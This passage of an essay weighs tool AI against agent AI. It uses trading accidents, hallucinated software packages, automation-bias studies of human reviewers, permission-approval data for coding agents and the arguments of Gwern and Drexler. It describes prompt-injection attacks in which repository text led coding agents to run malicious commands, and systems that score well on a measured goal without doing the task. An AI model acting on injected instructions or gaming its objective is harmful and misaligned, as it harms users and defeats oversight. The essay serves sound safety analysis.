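A program in the router repeated an instruction because the part that would have stopped it was missing. The loss can be explained without attributing a goal to anything in the router. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a profitable high-speed trading firm can't have many people in its trading loops, so losses mount before anyone can intervene. That explains why nobody approved each order, but not why Knight had no program to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The SEC criticised the lack of this control, which would have detected thousands of trades for every customer order. Knight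 also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved oddly.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their investigation of the crash as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

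Markets were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

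High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them, often to each other. Every resale added to the volume, so the company's program sold faster. At one point these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Much of the volume came from the same contracts being resold, so it didn't show that there were plenty of buyers, as high volume often does.

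Under such a rule, a program's own sales can cause it to sell more. If each contract it sells changes hands five times in the next minute, the program sells 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 further contracts in response, and the effect dies out. If each contract changes hands more than about eleven times, the program sells more than one further contract for each one it has sold, and its sales keep growing until it runs out of contracts. The two pricing programs had the same problem, with prices growing by a factor of 1.268 in each round.

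Two safeguards worked. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. In some of these trades, shares had sold for a penny or $100,000 because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody expected to use.

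Automatic pauses at many trading firms, another kind of safeguard, may have made things worse. The firms' systems paused when prices moved too far so that people could assess the risk. This protected the firms but took buyers out of the market, whereas the exchange's five-second halt stopped buyers and sellers together. After pausing, a significant number of firms withdrew completely.

The company's program comes closer to having a goal than the refund labeller or Knight's router does, because it adjusted its sales to hold a 9 per cent share of trading. But it followed a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, and the rule stayed the same when its own sales began to produce much of the volume it was reacting to. A limit on price or on contracts per minute would have slowed it, and the company had used such limits before.

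Hostile input may also have contributed. Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, later admitted to placing large sell orders that day that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, to push the price down. The programs that reacted to his orders didn't need a goal of their own. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders from one of his programs made up 20 to 29 per cent of all E-Mini sell orders waiting in the market. He cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. A legal commentary, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, objects that breaking the law on the day of the crash doesn't show that he caused it.

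### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there under almost any unused name. A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it normally produces an error message, but if a stranger has registered the name, the same command installs the stranger's code.

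Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named didn't exist at the time. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so checking a name with another supplier's model would not always catch the error.

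Attackers don't seem to be using most of these names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one carried malicious code. Researchers may have registered others to keep attackers out. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. Churilov tested single answers, and a system that looked names up first would presumably do better.

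In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen traces the spread of an invented package name. In October 2025, a GitHub user added 47 sets of instructions for coding agents to a public repository. A language model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two contained commands to run react-codeshift, a package that had never existed. Its name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other users copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By January 2026, the name appeared in 237 repositories.

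Eriksen then registered the name himself with an empty package. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because registry mirrors and security scanners fetch anything new. It had 12 more over the next five days, when he would have expected none. He concludes that agents were following the instructions. This is plausible, but one can't tell from a download count who made the requests, and Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells protection against such problems.

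Nobody was harmed, and the model had no goal that the false name would have served. People copied the error without checking it, and a program apparently acted on it. That program was probably an agent rather than a fixed pipeline, but a script that installs every package on a list would have done the same. An attacker could have used the error to cause harm only by registering the name before Eriksen did.

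Checking that a package exists before installing it protects against invented names only until somebody registers them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector that examined packages suggested by coding models small enough to run on a user's own computer. It flagged 179 suggestions as invented. About half of the names were already on PyPI, where the detector rated their descriptions as suspicious, so an existence check would have let them through. Some of those may be harmless. The detector gave several only slightly better than even odds of being fake, and one of them belongs to Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

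A list of approved packages is safer, because an invented name won't be on it even if somebody has registered that name. But a person has to add every new package, and people use coding tools to avoid that sort of work. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would take less work and would have blocked Eriksen's package, but an attacker could get around it by waiting a month.

### Text that a model treats as an instruction

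Some companies publish files that describe their products to AI agents. In August 2026, researchers found that such files on 120 web domains referred to resources that nobody had claimed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The researchers registered a package name that one company's documentation already mentioned. In less than an hour, a coding agent at a very large US company contacted a server the researchers controlled, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

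This was a test with no reported damage. The false reference was already in the documentation, so the agent was following what looked like ordinary advice from a trustworthy source. The text contained no hostile instructions, so screening for them would not have caught the false reference.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, demonstrated an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to look for security problems in an unfamiliar code repository. Text in the repository led an agent to run malicious commands on the user's machine despite its built-in protections. They argue that today's models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. They also warn about cases where an agent's outputs go to an automated pipeline that doesn't clean its inputs.

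An email could fool the shop's labeller in the same way, and the exact-match check would accept the label. Losses from such attacks can't be estimated from an error rate measured on ordinary emails. Ordinary errors affect 0.2 per cent of customers, roughly at random, but a person who finds wording that fools the labeller can use it on every order and tell others. The labeller doesn't need a goal of its own for this to happen, because the sender is the one pursuing a goal.

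Some safeguards work better against accidental errors than against hostile input. A second model from another supplier may catch a random mistake, but an attacker can keep rewriting an email until both models accept it. A limit on refunds per customer works against both errors and attacks because it applies no matter why the label was wrong.

### What accident reports leave out

These cases show that unchecked pipelines can cause serious losses even when the software has no goal, but they don't show how often this happens. Whether five published accidents are alarming or reassuring depends on whether a hundred companies ran such systems or ten million did. Churilov's study does have a denominator, but it counts wrong package names rather than the harm they caused.

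Published accidents are also unusually large or funny. A shop that pays a few hundred wrong refunds has no reason to publish anything. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated prices from it when the market opened, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC described this less famous loss in its order on Knight's far bigger accident of August 2012. Eisen found the fly book only because his lab wanted a copy, and he thought it very unlikely that he had found the only such case.

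The sources have biases. Regulators look for broken rules, so the SEC's order covers missing controls in much more detail than how other brokers avoided the same accident. Security companies look for weaknesses they can help fix. The reports on language models describe vulnerabilities that researchers found before attackers are known to have used them, and most involve agents. These reports are weaker evidence of harm than the three older accidents, and they provide little information about fixed pipelines that contain a language model.

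Statements about what would have prevented an accident also rely on hindsight. Knight needed a program to compare its router's inputs and outputs, but before the accident its engineers would have had to choose that control from a long list of others, most of which would never have been needed.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The refund system allows a fairer comparison of safeguards, because everyone can see the assumptions. Suppose the shop gets 3,000 genuine refund requests a day, at an even rate around the clock. After the bad update, it also pays 5,000 wrong refunds. The table gives the loss from wrong refunds before the weekly audit, with each safeguard used alone.

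| Safeguard | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35,000 | $1.4 million |
| Accept only the three exact labels | 35,000 | $1.4 million |
| Pay at most $100 per refund | 35,000 | $1.4 million |
| Pay at most 4,000 refunds a day | 17,500 | $700,000 |
| Shut down after 200 refunds within an hour | 125 | $5,000 |
| Hold payments for a day, check 200 labels each evening, and shut down if three or more are wrong | Almost certainly none | Almost certainly $0 |

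Checking the form of the output doesn't prevent this error, because the wrong label has the right form. The check prevents little besides the "not a refund" mistake. The $100 limit doesn't help because each wrong payment is small, though it would matter if the model also chose the amount. The daily limit halves the loss, but it blocks genuine refunds as well as wrong ones, so 1,500 customers a day don't get money the shop owes them.

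The hourly limit is the best of the purely automatic safeguards. The system normally pays about 133 refunds an hour, and after the update it pays about 333, so it reaches the limit of 200 in 36 minutes. But the limit would miss a smaller change. If the error rate rose only to 1 per cent, the system would pay about 167 refunds an hour and never shut down, and the shop would lose $40,000 a day. The limit would also shut the system down if genuine requests doubled after Christmas. After a few such false alarms, the shop's managers would probably raise the limit.

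Delaying payment makes the action reversible, which leaves time for a slower check. A sample of 200 labels contains at least three mistakes 99.8 per cent of the time when the error rate is 5 per cent, but less than 1 per cent of the time at the usual 0.2 per cent, so false alarms are rare. Customers wait a day longer for their money. A trading firm can't wait that long, but the exchanges achieved something similar after the flash crash by cancelling trades.

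To protect against hostile input, NVIDIA recommends tracing every path that untrusted text can take, in this case from a stranger's email to the payment script, then removing the path or cleaning the data along it. Another method is to mark everything derived from the email as untrusted and let the script act on marked data only after a new authorisation. NVIDIA considers this almost intractable in general for an agent that can loop, because one untrusted text may affect every later step.

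Fixed pipelines have an advantage over agents here, but the shop can't use it fully because its system exists to act on what strangers write. The shop can still make the script depend less on the label. Before paying, the script could look up the order, confirm that the customer has returned the goods, and check that nobody has already refunded the order. The customer with the missing screws, who hasn't sent anything back, would then get no money. These checks don't require a better model, and they work equally well against honest mistakes and hostile emails. For payments that still look doubtful, NVIDIA suggests asking a person for approval, which helps if the person reviews each payment before approving it.

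## Studies of whether human review of outputs prevents harm

The case for tool AI depends on a person who reads the output and can refuse to act on it. That person is a weaker safeguard if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Most experiments on this come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's judgment with a known diagnosis.

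### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each one, the researchers suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They had prepared the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that a new AI system had made them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

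| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping users. A system that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans would also be a poor product. A more accurate one would mislead its users less often, though they might trust it more.

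*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once alone and once with marks from an AI system, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated those harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to have protected them completely, but 30 readings are too few to rule out a modest effect of the false marks.

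People defer to other people as well as to AI. To separate the two effects, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers student work with a wrong mark and attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI system. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the right one if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the original. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. The study involved more than 1,300 Greek teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, and those who felt confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

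### Reviewers who reject right answers

A reviewer can also introduce errors by overruling correct outputs. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical program that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 patients there are 18 for whom only the program is right and 8 for whom only the doctor is. A doctor who overrules the program in half of these 26 cases, chosen at random, corrects 4 errors and adds 9 on average.

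*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In the experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer to each one, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, but the published counts imply that the model alone was right more often than the physicians were with its help.

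| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| Model wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the model's 92 errors, about a third, but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the model was right. If they had accepted every model answer, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128. This might not hold in a clinic, where a doctor also sees the patient. The questions came from public collections, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. The count also gives every error equal weight, but a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the most dangerous mistakes.

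The sources were meant to make the model's answers easier to check, but they were a poor safeguard when they seemed to support a wrong answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and the model disagreed. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign these opinions at random, and doctors who already found the model convincing may have read its sources generously.

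Other trials have failed to show that a doctor with AI is clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two from 2024 and 2025 that used GPT-4, and one from 2026 in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources but did not do better than the AI alone.

### Where review worked

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen part of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would later be removed from home. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of those cases. Children in this group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more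 families overall.

The teams used their own judgment as well as the score. The algorithm used past records, while the social workers also knew what the caller had just reported and could consider whether a visit would help. This probably explains much of the difference from the dermatology experiment, where the doctors and the model were given the same question. A reviewer with separate information has some way of telling which outputs are wrong. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because the law didn't allow an algorithm to decide alone.

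*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a similar benefit in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

Neither trial measured how well staff catch faulty scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova were able to study this at a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This is unusually good evidence because the errors were real and the staff were doing their ordinary work.

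A person with the final say may also use a prediction in a way its designers didn't want. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would be out of work. The predictions were meant to get caseworkers to spend more time on people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed how they spent their time, but not in the intended way.

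Review has worked in medicine too, at least when the AI was usually right. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those, or a tenth, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction. The share would be higher among errors that the pathologist would have avoided alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses, a figure that excludes any they overlooked. Doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall.

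Training doctors to expect AI errors doesn't seem to be enough to keep those errors from affecting their reasoning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got sound advice.

Warnings about particular answers may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three cases, the advice contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).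 Because the researchers had planted the errors, the other models had no particular reason to make them too. But models often make the same natural mistakes, and the light might wrongly show green for those.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

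An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read what they approve. If 3 per cent of the commands were bad, users who reviewed them perfectly would approve 97 per cent. But the approval rate does limit how many errors review can catch. On an ordinary day, the shop's refund system pays 3,000 genuine refunds and 200 wrong ones. A clerk who approved 97 per cent of these would reject 96, so at least 104 wrong refunds would get through even if the clerk read every email carefully.

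Nobody knows what share of Claude's commands are dangerous, and Anthropic thinks most are routine. The 97 per cent also leaves out commands that users have let Claude run without asking. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about certain kinds of command. Users reject some plans, so they don't approve everything by reflex, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger in it.

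To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now offers in place of the requests, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these as often as the rest, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

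Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though people who click through quickly also reach the fiftieth request sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, yet it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

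### When checking is cheap

Some outputs are safe to accept from an untrusted system because they are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anybody can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer.

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language have the same advantage. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. For the same reason, a model with a hidden goal would have almost no chance of getting a false proof accepted.

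In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such proofs used to require years of work by experts. Users of the libraries have to trust the proof checker and the statements of the properties, but not Claude.

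A human still needs to read that statement. If someone asks for a proven sorting program and defines success only as output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the definition, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, says that judging whether a theorem is worded correctly often takes human experts. The claims about the 123 libraries cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs can't crash or misuse memory, but they could still return a wrong answer.

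This method fails even for the refund labeller, because a proof would require a formal definition of wanting a refund, and nobody has one. A clerk can still check the label by reading the email. Forecasts are harder to check. If a system gives a probability of 0.05 to many similar events whose true probability is 0.10, it takes roughly 200 results to detect the mistake reliably. For a one-off event, the single result gives almost no evidence about whether the probability was right. Some flaws in a plan for reorganising a hospital or an economy appear only after people have carried it out.

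Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that users of a very capable tool could not verify its answers. The experiments on doctors measure how often people miss errors they are able to recognise, because in each one the researchers knew the right answer and a good specialist could have found it. The experiments therefore don't test Yudkowsky's claim, and they probably overstate how well review works when nobody can recognise the errors.

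### Correct answers in the wrong hands

A user's review does not protect against harm the user intends. In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government. They will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards.

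The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so an attack based on them would work for anyone who knew it, whether it was found by an agent or by an oracle that had no goals and stopped running after answering. A human reviewer who confirmed that the answer was correct would only make it more useful to a thief.

Making an attack easy to check can also make it easy to misuse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no live system depended on. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls the attack extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see that it recovers the keys. If the scheme were in use, code that convinced sceptics would also let criminals forge signatures. Withholding the code would delay misuse, but perhaps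 not for long, because two companies had made their discoveries independently within months of each other. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027.

Cryptographic attacks are easy to copy and run, but other dangerous knowledge requires equipment and practical skill, so a correct answer may not be enough to cause harm. In a small test in 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and others with only the internet. Experts gave the plans written with the model an average score of about 63 per cent, against about 25 per cent for the others. The test did not require participants to make anything.

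*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of harmless tasks in a real laboratory, resembling steps in work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with language models and 7 per cent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled results were compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than twice the success rate. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion, and today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025. The trial is still a good reason not to treat a good written plan as proof that somebody could carry it out.

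Someone other than the user has to guard against this kind of harm. A developer can refuse certain requests or restrict who has access, and a laboratory supplier can ask what an order is for. These measures apply equally to tools and agents, because the person supplies the goal in both cases.

### Reliance at scale

Harm can also build up from outputs that each look acceptable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this in "What failure looks like" (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, but actual safety is harder to score. At first, reducing reported crime also makes people safer. Later, the best way to improve the figures may be to discourage complaints and hide failures, so that citizens who rely on the figures feel safer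 than they are.

Christiano expected people to notice that something was wrong but struggle to agree on what it was or how to fix it, because the same kinds of system would shape the information they argued about. The failure in this half of the essay only requires people to keep choosing whatever scores well. Systems need goals of their own only in the other half, which is about systems that seek influence.

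In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments have to take some account of what people want because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies because they need workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, this pressure weakens even if nobody intends it. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which are often less responsive to their citizens. The effects may also reinforce each other, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to change the law.

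Much of that argument concerns AI that replaces people, and a tool replaces people less directly than an agent does. But a minister who accepts nearly every recommendation from a planning tool has handed over most of the decision to it, even though the minister still signs. The approval data from coding suggest that people can start accepting nearly everything within an afternoon, though a minister has more time per decision and more advisers than a programmer.

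A common objection is that institutions notice such drift and correct it. Voters remove governments, courts overturn decisions, and agencies drop software that doesn't work. In child protection, Oregon stopped using a risk-scoring tool in 2022, and the agency that Grimon and Mills studied allowed a randomised trial of its own tool. These are good reasons to doubt that decline would be steady or unnoticed.

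Such corrections need evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which neither the algorithm nor the social workers produced, to determine that children were better off. An agency that judged its tool by how often staff agreed with it couldn't tell whether agreement was rising because the tool was improving or because staff had stopped checking.

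## Usage data and surveys on whether tools stay tools

Human review takes time, and as AI gets faster, the owner of a system has more reason to remove the reviewer. Gwern Branwen developed this point in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will outcompete tools economically and will also be more intelligent.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

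1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. This can never exceed 1/h. If the person accounts for half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the pace.

Suppose the shop's model takes 20 seconds to label an email, and a clerk takes another 20 to approve the label. Removing the clerk would double the speed. If a new model is nine times faster, the total falls from 40 seconds to about 22, and the clerk's approval takes up 90 per cent of that time. Removing the clerk would then make the system ten times faster. Gwern concludes that an owner may eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in many ways, because it is so much quicker or cheaper.

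The law limits the time for one decision, not the number of decisions per day. The shop could hire ten clerks, or have one clerk check a tenth of the labels, and customers wouldn't notice a delay of 20 seconds. Extra clerks wouldn't help a trading firm, because the price would move before any of them could answer. The argument about speed is therefore strongest where each action must follow the last within seconds.

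Gwern adds that people may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where each player may use a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. The physicians who overruled a language model's correct answers also made the results worse. But chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, since the program has complete information about the position. The social workers who consulted a risk score had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

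Users also tend to want results rather than advice. People ask Google Maps for directions because they want to arrive, and many would prefer not to drive at all. Gwern's clearest commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one based on reinforcement learning. The new system's lead developer said in 2019 that it had been the site's largest single improvement in two years. The old system recommended familiar content, but with the new one, the developer said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube still only displays a list of videos, but it now selects them for their effect on the viewer.

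Gwern doubts that Google Maps is still a tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. The users' driving also changes road conditions, which feeds back into the data. The route planner on a phone has no goal, but the whole loop, including Google's staff, adapts to get more use, which makes it an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues.

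### Systems that choose what to learn from

Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug has an effect. If it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests narrow the answer to about one milligram, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it chose doses at random, it would need roughly a thousand tests or more.

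AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learnt to predict the moves in human games and then played against itself. Gwern credits self-play with taking it from professional level to well beyond any human, because self-play let the program explore positions that never occurred in the human games.

Such gaps in the data also affect safety. Programs trained only on human games of Go can respond badly to strategies so poor that no competent person would play them. Gwern points out that a tool that is safe in the sense of having no goals might still be dangerous, because it becomes unreliable as soon as it leaves familiar situations.

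However, most of Gwern's examples of agency are much milder than the kind that safety researchers worry about. One is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Every chatbot uses it, even one that only answers questions. The laboratory's search follows a fixed rule and could run as a tool that suggests each dose to a scientist. These examples are good evidence that choosing helps a system learn, but much weaker evidence that the best systems must act in the outside world or have lasting goals.

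### A short proof that agents can match tools

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. It can therefore do as well as the tool when other actions don't help, and better when they do. If T is the set of options open to the tool, A is the larger set open to the agent, and V(a) is the value of option a, then

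the maximum of V(a) over A ≥ the maximum of V(a) over T.

This holds whenever one set contains the other. But it compares the best option in each set, and the agent first has to find its best option. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

Suppose that answering a customer's question is worth $10 to the shop, while the agent's extra option, sending a free part, is worth $4. If the agent needs 50 attempts to learn that the free part is worth less, it loses 50 × $6 = $300. With 100 customers, the agent earns $700 and the tool earns $1,000. With 100,000 customers, the same $300 loss hardly matters.

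The proof also depends on V measuring what people care about. An agent with more options may find more ways to score well without doing the task, as in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, where trained models scored points without completing a lap. The agent's real value can therefore be lower than the tool's, even though its best score on V is at least as high.

The costs of giving a system more options are missing too. A hostile email can make the labeller output the wrong word, but it might make an agent with access to the shop's files send the customer database to a stranger. A shop that has to pay for security and insurance might sensibly buy the tool, even though the agent could in principle imitate it.

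### Bounded services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI would take over more and more tasks, but denied that this required a general agent with goals of its own. He argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. If one of the services is developing new services, the collection can cover any task without any part having a broad goal. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

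To design an aircraft, for example, one system could propose designs, others could criticise and test them, and engineers could choose among those that passed. Each component would have a bounded task and stay fixed until its developers upgraded it. Engineers could test the components separately, and Drexler argued that independent systems could check each other's work. Language models share errors, which weakens this last argument.

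In response to the argument about speed, Drexler agreed that competition would push people to let AI control tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he argued that strategic decisions take longer and their quality matters more, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to people. If a company takes six months to carry out a plan and its directors need two days to choose one, removing the directors saves only about 1 per cent of the time. Leaders can also approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses, as governments have done with nuclear weapons.

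This reply works well for decisions that are rare and slow, but less well where a strategy consists of thousands of small choices that nobody reviews. Drexler's account also doesn't capture the demand for open-ended agents well, since plenty of people would like a system that earns money for them without supervision.

Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He thought advanced services would make such agents easier to build. Services could also help malicious users or please the people they harm, and several services might interact in a way that resembles an agent. He hoped safer systems would arrive first and help people manage the dangerous ones.

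Current AI only partly matches what Drexler expected. Developers sell one general model for translation, coding and planning instead of a collection of specialized systems. But companies do use these models for bounded jobs, often with other models checking the results.

### Whether a ban on agents would be easier to enforce

Gwern's argument also suggests that an agreement to build only tools would be unstable, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues instead that society will have to agree on a stopping point sooner or later, because however safe an AI design is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. It argues that oracles may be a good stopping point, since they could already provide much of the benefit.

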